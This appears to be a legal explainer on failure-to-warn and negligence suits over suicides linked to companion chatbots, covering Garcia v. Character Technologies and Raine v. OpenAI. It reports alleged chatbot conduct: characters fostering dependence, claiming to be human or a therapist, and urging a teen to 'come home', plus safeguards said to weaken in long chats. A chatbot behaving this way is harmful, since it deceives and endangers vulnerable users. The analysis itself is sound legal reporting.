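# Failure-to-warn and negligence lawsuits over psychological harm from companion chatbots

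## The law on warnings and harmful words before the chatbot cases

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system that users treat as a friend, partner or confidant, whether or not its maker sells it as one. Since October 2024, families in the United States have sued the makers of these chatbots over suicides and other psychological harm. They allege that the companies knew or should have known that a chatbot could draw users towards self-harm or foster emotional dependence, but neither warned of the danger nor designed their chatbots to guard against it. Emotional dependence here means relying on a chatbot for emotional support so much that it harms the user or displaces other relationships. The two best-known suits are *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought in a federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son died, and *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of a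 16-year-old brought in a California state court.

The families' lawyers based these cases on tort law, the mostly judge-made state law that lets an injured person recover money from whoever is legally responsible. Its rules on warnings developed from disputes over dynamite fuse, golf carts, asbestos and cigarettes.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff alleges that a product caused harm because its maker did not adequately disclose a risk it knew of or could have known of. Plaintiffs can bring the claim under strict product liability or negligence. Under strict product liability, the maker is liable for harm from a defective product without proof that the maker was careless. In negligence, the plaintiff has to show that the maker had a legal duty to take reasonable care and failed to do so.

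In 1976, the Supreme Court of Florida adopted the strict liability rule in § 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American law by a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under the model jury instructions in the court's *In re: Standard Jury Instructions in Civil Cases* (2015), a product is defective when reasonable warnings could have reduced or avoided its foreseeable risks and their absence makes it unreasonably dangerous. The negligence instruction concerns the company's conduct and defines reasonable care as giving appropriate warnings about risks that the company knew or should have known were part of the product's foreseeable use.

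In California, both forms of the claim require knowledge of the risk. The leading case concerned Carl Anderson, an electrician who worked around asbestos at the Long Beach Naval Shipyard from 1941 to 1976 and sued the manufacturers over lung disease. The trial judge excluded evidence that nobody could have known of the danger when the companies sold the material. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), Justice Panelli held for the California Supreme Court that such evidence was admissible, because strict liability for a missing warning required actual or constructive knowledge of the risk. He reasoned that without that limit a manufacturer would become the "virtual insurer" of its product's safe use. For constructive knowledge, California courts hold a manufacturer to what an expert in its field would know, so a company cannot defend itself by saying it never read the research.

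An invented case shows how the elements fit together. A company distributes an app with a chatbot character. Its own user research shows that some teenagers become dependent on the character, lose sleep and drop their friends, and it publishes nothing about this. A 14-year-old girl becomes dependent and ends up in psychiatric care. Her mother would have deleted the app if anyone had told her. A strict liability claim under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025), the state's model jury instruction, has seven elements:

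1. The company made, distributed or sold the product. It did, provided that an app counts as a product, which is a contested point.
2. The risk was known, or knowable from generally accepted science, at the time of distribution. The user research settles this.
3. The risk was a substantial danger in intended or foreseeable use. Long nightly conversations are what the company built the app for.
4. Ordinary consumers would not have recognised the risk. Many parents would take the app for a toy, though this element gets harder to prove as news of the danger spreads.
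5. The company gave no adequate warning.
6. The girl suffered harm.
7. The lack of a warning was a substantial factor in that harm. With a warning, the mother would have removed the app.

The negligence version, in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1222. Negligence* (2025), has nearly the same elements but also requires proof that a reasonable company in the same position would have warned. If a prudent seller could reasonably have stayed silent, the negligence claim fails, while under strict liability it doesn't matter whether the silence was reasonable. In practice the difference can be small. In one California case against Johnson & Johnson, the court reasoned that by rejecting the strict liability warning claim, the jury had in effect rejected the negligent failure-to-warn claim too.

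Now change one fact. The mother taps through every notice on every app and has never read one. The first six elements stand and the seventh falls, because a warning she would not have read could not have saved her daughter. Florida courts apply this strictly. One of the Florida District Courts of Appeal (1991) dealt with a painter who had not read the label on a paint can, and held that an inadequate label could not then be the proximate cause of the injury. (Proximate cause is a link between fault and harm that the law treats as close enough for liability.)

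Suppose instead that the mother reads notices, but had already learned about dependence from a magazine and let her daughter keep the app. Causation fails again, since she would have learned nothing new from the warning. Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, set out both of these state rules in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025). Under them, there is no proximate cause if the warning went unread or the plaintiff already knew of the risk. If the danger were common knowledge, rather than something this mother happened to know, the fourth element would fail and the company would have had no duty to warn. A Florida appeals court held that there is no duty to warn of obvious dangers in a 2022 case over keyboard dusting spray, outlined in the law firm Rumberger's *Florida Product Liability Law*.

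### Why the same complaint attacks the design

In a design-defect claim, the plaintiff alleges that the product itself was unreasonably dangerous, whatever warnings came with it. Under Florida's jury instructions, as revised in the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re: Standard Jury Instructions in Civil Cases* (2020), a plaintiff may prove this by showing either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use or that the risks of the design outweighed its benefits. California has much the same two tests.

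In the invented case, a design claim would fault the company for how it built the app, such as a character that pleads with a tired teenager to stay online or the lack of an age check, rather than for the missing notice. The mother would have to show that her daughter would have escaped harm but for that design, and whether the mother reads notices would matter far less. The main reason to plead both claims is that a parent who ignores notices can lose on warnings and still win on design. A company with a defensible design may also still owe a warning, because under California law even a flawlessly designed product can be defective if it lacks one. Plaintiffs do not have to choose between strict liability and negligence either. California courts instruct juries on both when the evidence supports both, though Florida's committee on jury instructions has cautioned that putting negligence and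 defective design to one jury can produce an inconsistent verdict.

### Whether courts presume that people heed warnings

The seventh element requires proof of what a person would have done with a warning nobody gave. *The Heeding Presumption and Its Application* (Bohmholdt, 2003) noted that many states ease that burden with a "heeding presumption". The presumption comes from comment j to § 402A, which favours sellers by allowing one who has given a warning to assume that people will read and heed it. Courts reversed this and presumed, in the plaintiff's favour, that the person would have heeded an adequate warning.

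California has no such presumption. Bexis (2014), a blogger on the defence side of drug and device litigation who openly dislikes the presumption, surveyed all fifty states and listed several California decisions rejecting it. The plaintiffs' bar reads the law the same way. Plaintiff Magazine's *A warning about your failure-to-warn case* cites *Huitt v. Southern California Gas Co.* (2010), in which the plaintiffs lost because they had no evidence that a warning from the gas company would have reached them.

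Florida law is less clear. Bexis found no Florida product liability ruling on the presumption, only a passing remark in *Sta-Rite Industries v. Levey* (2004) that a court must assume "a sufficiently emphatic warning would have made the difference". A later appeals decision, *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Rosena Nelson* (Judge Thomas, 2022), points the other way. The court threw out a verdict for a man who had smoked from 1954 to 2018, partly because nobody had shown that a warning before 1969 would have made him stop. He had ignored the printed warnings for the next 49 years, so the evidence would probably have defeated a presumption even if Florida had one. The opinion does not mention the presumption, so it can't be read as abolishing it. But it requires the plaintiff to show that a warning would more likely than not have changed the outcome, and a Florida family would be unwise to count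 on a lighter burden.

Bexis's objection to the presumption is also relevant to chatbots. Some warnings explain how to use a product safely and are easy to follow. Others disclose a risk that comes with any use, so the only way to heed them is to give up the product, and millions of smokers have kept smoking despite such warnings. If dependence on a chatbot arises only from heavy use at night, a parent can act on a warning by setting limits, but if any use carries the risk, the parent has to testify that they would have removed the app.

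### Suicide as an independent act

Causation is harder to establish when the harm is a suicide. Courts traditionally regarded suicide as a deliberate act of the person who died, which broke the chain of causation between anyone else's fault and the death. A California appeals court softened this rule in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960). It held that a negligent defendant may be liable if the negligence produced a suicidal impulse the person could not control, but not if the person understood the act and could have refrained from it.

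In Florida, a defendant who owed no legal duty is not liable for another person's suicide. The classic way to acquire such a duty is to take custody of the person, as a hospital does, and Florida courts tie the hospital's duty to its ability to supervise, monitor and restrain the patient. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court similarly held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man owed him no professional duty to prevent his death.

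Neither rule is absolute. Florida imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others, if they can control that risk. On causation, the 2015 Florida instructions allow liability despite a later intervening act if that act was reasonably foreseeable and the defect or negligence contributed substantially to the harm. Evidence of what a company knew is therefore relevant to both duty and causation. An internal report that distressed users were talking to the chatbot about suicide would help to prove that the company knew of the risk and that a suicide was foreseeable.

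### Words, games and the First Amendment

Courts were also unwilling to treat ideas as products. *Watters v. TSR* is the closest of the older cases to the chatbot suits. A mother sued the maker of the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons after her son's suicide, arguing among other things that the company should have warned of the game's psychological dangers. The federal appeals court ruled against her in 1990, declining to extend strict liability to "words or pictures" and regarding the suicide as the boy's own act. In *Wilson v. Midway Games* (2002), a mother alleged that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), the parents of children killed in a school shooting sued the makers of games, a film and websites. Both courts distinguished the physical product from its content. Under this reasoning, a game cartridge is defective if it catches fire,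 but not because its story gives someone a terrible idea.

Software made that distinction hard to apply well before the chatbot suits. Ayanian notes in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that courts have typically viewed software as a service, and a California trial court took much the same view of Facebook in 2023. But a Florida trial court held in 2022 that the Lyft app was a product for purposes of a claim that it distracted drivers, and in 2023 the federal judge overseeing the social media addiction cases in California let claims over particular platform features go ahead. Plaintiffs learned to sue over the design of the software rather than the words it carried. It is harder to separate the two in a companion chatbot, because the design generates the words.

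Defendants in media cases also raised a separate defence under the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech, because a damages award can restrict speech as effectively as a statute. The trial court in *Watters* held that the guarantee covered Dungeons & Dragons booklets, and the court in *Wilson* extended it to video games that resemble films or books. The US Supreme Court settled the point for games in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), reasoning that they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, as books and plays do. The First Amendment also protects the audience. In *Zamora v. Columbia Broadcasting System* (1979), a federal court in Florida reasoned that unusually sensitive viewers should not limit what everyone else could watch. People had created the words and pictures in all of these cases, so it was open to argument whether the same protection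 covers sentences that a language model generates.

### Section 230

In 1996, Congress added another protection, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. For example, it protects a forum when one user defames another. It does not cover the service's own content, and the statute counts as a content provider anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

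Section 230, the federal law that generally protects online services from liability for what their users post, blocked some failure-to-warn claims but not others. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, let one proceed in *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), where a modelling website allegedly knew that two men were using it to find victims and did not warn its members. In *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024), which arose partly from a teenager's suicide, the same court barred product liability claims against an anonymous messaging app, including one for failure to warn, because the harm came from other users' bullying messages.

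In a chatbot conversation, the company's own model writes the reply, rather than another user, which makes the company look at least partly like a content provider under Section 230. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested this during the 2023 argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, remarking that AI can generate content that goes beyond selecting or digesting what others have written. The argument for immunity is that a model responds to the user's prompt by recombining text that other people wrote, and that courts have long protected search engines that excerpt other people's pages. This argument is weakest when the output is new and addressed to one person, as a companion chatbot's usually is. Character Technologies and Google rested their 2025 motions to dismiss *Garcia* mainly on the First Amendment and on the argument that the app was not a product, and Judge Conway's ruling does not mention Section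 230.

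## Garcia v. Character Technologies, from complaint to settlement and bankruptcy

Megan Garcia, a Florida lawyer and mother of three, sued in October 2024 over the death of her eldest son, Sewell Setzer III, who had died by suicide that February at age 14. The main defendant was Character Technologies, which ran Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbot "characters" set up by the company or by other users. Garcia also sued the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, along with Google and its parent company, Alphabet. The case settled before trial, so the account below of Sewell's last year is what Garcia alleged, and no court has found it to be true.

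### What Garcia alleged

The following allegations appear in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025). Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023. Most of the characters he talked to imitated figures from *Game of Thrones*, and some of those conversations were romantic or sexual. Another character claimed to be a licensed therapist. Within a couple of months he had withdrawn to his bedroom and quit his basketball team. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a single day without one character, Daenerys Targaryen. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and wrote to the Daenerys character, which asked him to "come home", and he died soon afterwards. The *Order* misprints the year of his death as 2025, but the ABA Journal's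 *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* gives the correct date.

For the failure-to-warn claims, Garcia also had to identify risks that the company knew about and did not disclose. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against Character.AI Over Teen's Suicide* (Miller and Lennett, 2024) goes through the 126-page complaint claim by claim. Garcia alleged that the company trained its model on data known to contain toxic and sexually explicit material, and that it exploited the ELIZA effect, people's tendency to credit a conversational machine with human intelligence, while knowing that minors are especially prone to it. The app was rated suitable for ages 12 and over until August 2024. Garcia wanted the court to order a warning to children and parents that the app was unsuitable for minors.

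Garcia traced the defendants' knowledge of the risk back to Google, where Shazeer and De Freitas had worked on an earlier chatbot model called LaMDA. According to the complaint, they wanted to release LaMDA to the public in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had raised concerns that users might "ascribe too much meaning to the text". To explain why, the complaint quoted *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on large language models by the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues, which argues that people assume someone stands behind words in a language they speak. The founders left Google in November 2021 and launched Character.AI about a year later.

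If true, this is good evidence that the founders had heard of the risk that users would mistake a chatbot for someone who means what they say, but much weaker evidence that they foresaw a teenager's suicide. The concern was about language models in general. At trial, Garcia would probably have needed evidence more specific to Character Technologies, such as the company's own records of distressed young users.

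### Warnings and duty

The defendants filed motions to dismiss, which ask a judge to end a case early because the alleged facts, even if true, support no legal claim. Judge Anne Conway therefore had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. She heard argument in April 2025 and allowed all but one claim to proceed in May.

On failure to warn, the defence argued that Garcia had not alleged that she habitually monitored her son's technology, used parental controls or read software warnings. Conway repeated the Florida rules on unread warnings and known risks, but she knew of no authority requiring a plaintiff to plead a history of heeding warnings. She found it sufficient that Garcia alleged she would have kept Sewell off the app and sought other help for him if she had known of the dangers.

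A trial would have been harder for Garcia. The defence could have asked her under oath which app notices she had ever read. She could have answered that she and Sewell's father found him a therapist and confiscated his phone when they thought social media was the trouble, so they would probably have acted on a warning about Character.AI. But Sewell got the phone back within days, and a jury might have doubted that any warning would have kept him away from the character for long.

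Negligence also required a duty of care. Garcia conceded that the defendants never had physical custody of Sewell, but argued that their control over an app aimed at minors should count instead. Conway rejected this argument because Garcia cited no authority for it. She accepted the other basis for a duty, that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk which they could control. She wrote that the complaint was "replete with allegations" that the defendants knew of the dangers, and that they had released the app anyway. The LaMDA material therefore supported both the duty of care and the failure-to-warn claim.

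### Which parts of the app count as a product

The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service rather than a product, which would have defeated the strict liability claims. Conway separated Garcia's allegations about content, such as the sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide, from her allegations about design. The design allegations were that the app did not check ages, gave users no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had characters that imitated human mannerisms. Conway held that the app is a product so far as the claims arise from defects in the app, but not so far as they arise from the ideas or expressions in it.

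She added that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". A defendant could fairly object that this reasoning lets plaintiffs reintroduce almost any complaint about content as a complaint about design. The reasoning is most convincing for the missing age check, which has nothing to do with what a character says, and least convincing for the human mannerisms, because the characters' "uhm" and "heh" are words, as is a character's claim to be a real person.

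Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, had told Miller and Lennett in 2024 that tort claims would be hard to win because courts don't usually treat such software as a product. He saw more promise in the claims for deceptive trade practices and intentional infliction of emotional distress. The product claims survived, as did the deceptive practices claim, which rested partly on characters that insisted they were human. Conway dismissed the emotional-distress claim without leave to amend. Florida law typically requires offensive physical contact for such a claim, and the conduct in this case took place entirely through a screen. It was also aimed at Sewell, and his mother was not present.

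Calo also doubted that the company could hide behind Section 230, a question on which Conway's order gives no guidance.

### Google's part

Google said that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI. Garcia replied that Google had supplied a component. Conway agreed that merely publishing technology that Character Technologies then imitated would not be enough. But Garcia had also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's development, and that the app could not have run without the specialised computing hardware Google provided. These allegations, together with the claim that the model's humanlike manner was the defect that harmed Sewell, were enough for Conway to treat Google, for the time being, as the maker of a defective part.

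Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. That claim requires that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing, not just that it should have known. Conway held that the alleged internal reports on LaMDA could support an inference of actual knowledge. That inference is indirect, because the reports concerned Google's own model, not the app Sewell used.

The other requirement was substantial assistance, which routine business services do not provide. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court had refused to hold Twitter liable for aiding an Islamic State attack merely because the group used the platform like everyone else. Conway distinguished that case because Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs. Two technology industry groups, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress, disagreed, arguing that *Taamneh* requires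 intentional participation in the wrong and that the ruling would leave every provider of internet infrastructure unsure of its legal position.

In August 2024 Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal that licensed its model to Google, and Google rehired both founders. A Google spokesperson told the New York Times that Google had access to the underlying models but not to Character.AI's products or data.

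### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment barred the whole suit. Character Technologies relied on its users' right to receive what the chatbot produced, not on any right of the chatbot itself, and Conway allowed it to assert its users' right. Courts have long let sellers defend their customers' rights, as when the Supreme Court let a beer vendor challenge a law that stopped young men, but not young women, from buying weak beer.

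The company then had to show that the output was speech, and Conway was not persuaded. The defence compared the characters to video game characters and to people on social media, both of which have won First Amendment protection. She replied that the comparison depends on how a chatbot resembles those things, and that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model, the kind of system that generates a chatbot's replies) are speech. She read the cases as requiring speech to express something.

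Conway drew on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about how social media companies moderate posts. The majority treated a platform's selection of posts as expressive. In a concurrence, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked how far that reasoning extends. If a company's managers decide to exclude posts that support some position and write an algorithm to remove them, the algorithm carries out a choice that people made. Barrett compared this with managers telling an AI tool to remove whatever is "hateful", where a language model determines what that covers. She asked whether any person had then made an expressive choice, and left the question open. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second case, because nobody at the company had chosen the particular sentences that Sewell read.

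She concluded that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output is speech "at this stage", which is narrower than ruling that chatbot output is unprotected. She found the defendants' constitutional argument for dismissal incomplete, so they could raise a better one once there was evidence about how the model works. She cited other decisions in which judges had declined to dismiss cases at an early stage because there was no binding authority. Even if she had found that the output was speech, the court would still have had to decide whether the First Amendment barred these claims. Barrett's opinion is also weak support, because Barrett wrote only for herself, about removing other people's posts, and mostly in questions.

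Conway's reasoning also contains a tension. To show that listeners have rights of their own, she quoted Justice Antonin Scalia's remark that the First Amendment is written in terms of "speech", not speakers. If that is right, it is not obvious why protection should depend on whether a human chose the words, since a teenager gets the same ideas from a story whoever or whatever wrote it.

The free speech group FIRE called Conway's analysis "cursory" and argued that the First Amendment must protect AI output as it protects expression made with any other tool. That comparison fits someone who uses a chatbot to draft an essay and puts their name to it better than it fits the user of a companion chatbot, who is also the audience. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warned that the ruling would encourage more suits, and that early wins of this kind might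 give plaintiffs false hope, or lawyers might "overrun and extinguish the AI industry".

Garcia's lawyers saw the decision differently. Meetali Jain called it "historic", according to NDTV's *Google, AI Firm Faces Lawsuit After Mother Blames Chatbot For Son's Suicide*. Her organisation, Tech Justice Law, goes further in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, saying Conway concluded that chatbot outputs lack the human intent needed for speech. Conway did not say that, and she even agreed with the defendants that Garcia's proposed test of expressive intent belongs to cases about conduct, such as flag burning.

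Garcia had already made a better reply in her March 2025 brief. As quoted in Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, she argued that the issue was the defendants' decision to design a chatbot that they knew, or should have known, would behave this way. The speech question matters much less if a jury can find fault with the missing age check without judging the chatbot's output. But this reply cannot save the parts of her case that depend on what the characters said.

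### The attempt at an early appeal

A defendant who loses a motion to dismiss in federal court normally has to wait until the end of the case to appeal. The trial judge can make an exception for a controlling and debatable question of law if an immediate appeal might end the case much sooner. Character Technologies asked for an immediate appeal on the First Amendment, and Google asked for one on aiding and abetting.

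Outside groups supported them. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argued that first rulings on a new speech technology have an outsized and lasting effect. The Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, two digital rights groups, also backed an appeal in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025). Conway declined to consider the briefs. She turned away four as unhelpful to the decision she had to make, according to Mealey's *Judge Won’t Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025).

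The family granted that the speech questions might be important but said that answering them early would do little to advance the case, according to Mealey's in *Family* (2025). Conway refused the appeal in July 2025, so no higher court reviewed the order. According to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), she reasoned that the case would go forward even if the appeals court reversed her, and that the appeals court would have to examine Garcia's factual allegations rather than a pure question of law. FIRE, by contrast, had said that the speech issue would decide the lawsuit.

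Garcia filed an amended complaint on 1 July with more detail on Google's role and the app's technical design (MLex, *Florida parents file amended US complaint against Character Technologies, Google*, 2025). In May, the court had rejected the founders' argument that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them, but it allowed them to raise the argument again after 90 days, which they did. In September, Garcia told a US Senate subcommittee that her lawyers had read Sewell's last messages but that she had not been allowed to, because Character Technologies claimed them as trade secrets (*Testimony of Megan Garcia*, 2025). She asked Congress to give parents access to their children's data.

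### The settlement

On 7 January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle after mediation. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or show good cause to reopen it. The parties did not announce the terms.

The settlement contains no finding that anyone was liable. No jury decided whether the company knew enough to owe a warning, whether a warning would have kept Sewell off the app, or whether the chatbot caused his death. Conway's order still stands and other judges may find it persuasive, but a trial court's ruling does not bind other courts. By settling, Character Technologies and Google also gave up their chance to have the order overturned on appeal.

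### Bankruptcy and the sale of the app

Nine months later, on 12 October 2026, Character Technologies filed in Delaware for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which allows a company to reorganise or sell itself under court supervision. Two days later, a coalition of state attorneys general filed a notice that any sale would have to deal with "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues". Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) notes that this was not yet an objection. The states also alleged that the company had marketed the app as harmless entertainment while knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks, which is close to Garcia's theory.

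*Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) lists the assets for sale as the company's AI models, its training datasets and its users' private conversations. In November, Jones urged the court to pause the sale until it knew how the company had built the models and whether the company had any right to the data. The auction was scheduled for 1 December, and the opening bid of $10 million came from a company formed one day earlier. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reported that the deal put no privacy limits on the buyer. By then the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia had joined the opposition. In a statement quoted by Giella in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, Maryland's attorney general, Anthony Brown, said that children had trusted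 the chatbots with their "innermost thoughts and deepest fears".

The bankruptcy makes recovery from Character Technologies slower and less certain for people with unresolved injury claims. A Chapter 11 filing automatically halts most lawsuits against the company. People with injury claims become creditors and usually rank behind secured lenders. Bankruptcy courts often let a buyer take a company's assets free of old claims, so a family may be unable to sue the app's new owner over harm that occurred before the sale. The opening bid was less than 0.5 per cent of the value of the 2024 Google deal, and the costs of the bankruptcy also come out of the proceeds. Liability insurance could add to the money available, and claimants can ask the court to let a suit proceed so they can recover from the insurance.

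How minors' data is handled also matters to these claimants, because chat logs are likely to be the best evidence of what a character said to a child. Keeping the logs out of a sale would protect the child's privacy, but a family that plans to sue also needs someone to preserve them.

The automatic stay in bankruptcy does not normally protect other defendants, so claimants can still pursue Google and the founders. Conway's rulings on component parts and aiding and abetting are therefore more useful to claimants now than in 2025, when Character Technologies could still pay. Google settled before anyone had to prove either theory.

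## Raine v. OpenAI and the ChatGPT cases that followed

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court on 26 August 2025, three months after Judge Conway let most of *Garcia* go ahead. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, aged 16. Unlike Character.AI, which offered conversation with invented characters, ChatGPT was a general-purpose assistant that OpenAI did not market as a companion. Adam first used it for help with geometry and chemistry. According to the Raines' *Complaint* (2025), within a few months he was telling it about his anxiety and then about thoughts of suicide, and it had become his closest confidant.

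ChatGPT's general purpose both helps and hurts the family's case. Parents are less likely to see danger in a homework aid than in an app full of romantic characters, so it should be easier to show that ordinary consumers would not have recognised the risk. But a general-purpose assistant has many benefits that a jury can weigh against the risks of its design, and OpenAI can say that it never meant ChatGPT for this use. The Raines answer that the use was foreseeable. They quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whom they also sued, as saying that teenagers use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach", and that "we haven't figured that out yet".

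### What the Raines say OpenAI kept quiet about

The suit has seven causes of action: strict liability for defective design, strict liability for failure to warn, negligent design, negligent failure to warn, violation of California's Unfair Competition Law, wrongful death, and a survival action. The wrongful death claim seeks compensation for the parents' own loss, while the survival action covers claims Adam could have brought himself. The unfair competition count alleges, among other things, that ChatGPT practised psychology without a licence.

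In the strict liability warning count, the Raines allege that OpenAI failed to warn consumers, including teenagers and their parents, about the risk of psychological dependency, exposure to harmful content, the limits of the safety features, and the special dangers to vulnerable minors. In the negligence count, they list nearly the same failures, but add that the safety features were easy to get around and that OpenAI owed the warning to users' families as well as to users. They argue that a prudent company would have set clear age restrictions, disclosed the dependency risk prominently, warned against substituting ChatGPT for human relationships, and told parents how to monitor its use.

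The Raines allege causation in less detail. They say adequate warnings would have let them prevent or monitor Adam's use and made him more sceptical of ChatGPT. Since California does not presume that people heed warnings, the Raines will need evidence of how a warning would have reached them and what they would have done next. They say they learned of his conversations only by searching his devices after his death. A notice shown only on Adam's screen would probably not have reached them either.

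### The moderation flags

The Raines have records about Adam himself, whereas the evidence of what the defendants knew in *Garcia* came mostly from concerns at Google about an earlier model. The Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image for signs of self-harm and other dangers. It flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50 per cent confidence and 23 with more than 90 per cent. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. By March he was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT, whose memory feature had recorded that he was 16. They also allege that the software never ended a conversation, although ChatGPT routinely refused requests for copyrighted text.

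These figures support the design claims more directly than the warning claims. They suggest that OpenAI could detect a crisis but did not connect its detection tools to anything that would interrupt one. A failure-to-warn claim requires a risk in the product that the maker knew or could have known about. Flags on one boy's account show mainly that he was in danger, and flags from many users would be much better evidence of such a risk. The Raines allege that OpenAI's internal data showed a sharp rise in such crises, but they plead this "on information and belief", meaning that they think it is true but cannot yet document it.

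OpenAI might reply that no employee read the scores, but that would not settle the matter, because constructive knowledge is enough and the company could have looked at its own data. According to the complaint, the software gave a self-harm score of zero to the last photograph Adam uploaded, which showed preparations for suicide. That score makes it harder to say that OpenAI knew what was happening that night, but it also hurts the company's defense by showing that a safety feature had limits users had not heard about.

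### What the amendment added

The Raines amended their complaint in October 2025. The *First Amended Complaint* (2025) kept the same causes of action but added a history of OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT's behavior. In July 2022, the rules required the model to refuse requests for self-harm content with a reply such as "I can't answer that". In May 2024, five days before OpenAI launched GPT-4o, the model Adam used, a new document, the Model Spec, said that the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation" when users raised mental health. In February 2025, two months before Adam died, OpenAI left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and put it in a section on taking extra care in risky situations.

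Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, told TIME that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards in an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement". The documents give some support to the claim of a deliberate relaxation, but much less to the alleged motive. The 2022 rule covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which the Raines overstate in their amended complaint as a ban on discussing suicide at all. Under the 2024 text, the model was also supposed to encourage people to seek support and give them crisis resources. A company might make that change because flatly refusing to talk to a frightened teenager is cruel. The Raines would need internal messages or testimony to show that the motive was engagement.

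TIME wrote that the family's lawyers will have to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them. That is roughly the test for the punitive damages the family wants, but the failure-to-warn claims can be won by proving less.

The amendment also changed the warning counts. In the negligence count, the Raines now allege that a reasonable company would also have told users, their families and regulators two more things: the safeguards weaken in the course of ordinary chats, and OpenAI no longer programmed ChatGPT to refuse to discuss suicide. Including regulators is odd, since California's jury instructions on failure to warn are about a product's users, and the count does not specify which regulator OpenAI should have told. On the programming change, OpenAI can point out that it published the Model Spec. The Raines can reply that hardly any parent reads a technical document about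 model behaviour, and that a warning has to reach the people at risk to do any good.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reported that the company called Adam's death "a tragedy" but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. OpenAI made three main factual arguments and also invoked Section 230.

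The first was that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, pointing him to "crisis resources and trusted individuals", according to Carrier Management (2025). This is a weak answer to the warning counts, because telling a person in distress where to find help doesn't warn him about dangers in the product, such as that the chatbot might foster dependence or become less safe as the conversation goes on. The messages also went only to Adam, while the Raines say that OpenAI owed his parents a warning as well. They also argue that the referrals made matters worse by creating a false impression of safety while the conversation continued.

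A referral can include a warning. The amended complaint cites an open letter from a group of clinicians, who proposed that ChatGPT respond to suicidal thoughts with "I am not a human and cannot provide the support you need", followed by a suggestion to contact a trusted person or a crisis line. The first part warns the user about the product, and the second is a referral. If some of OpenAI's 100 messages said something similar, they would be stronger evidence of a warning. The full chat logs should show whether they did, and whether ChatGPT often gave no warning at all, as the Raines allege.

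The referrals help OpenAI more on other issues. In negligence, they are evidence that it took some care. On causation, a jury might doubt that a boy who did not follow 100 suggestions to seek help would have acted on a warning about dependency. That argument does not defeat the claim that his parents would have acted on one.

OpenAI's second point was that Adam had told ChatGPT he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he started using it. The family's own complaint quotes him as saying he had been suicidal since he was about 11, so they can hardly dispute the history. This is probably OpenAI's best argument on causation. The Raines have to show that the missing warning or the design was a substantial factor in his death, and an expert witness could say that he was at grave risk regardless. But a defendant is not excused merely because the person it harmed was already vulnerable,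 and Adam's vulnerability is also evidence of foreseeability, because OpenAI knows about it from what he typed into ChatGPT.

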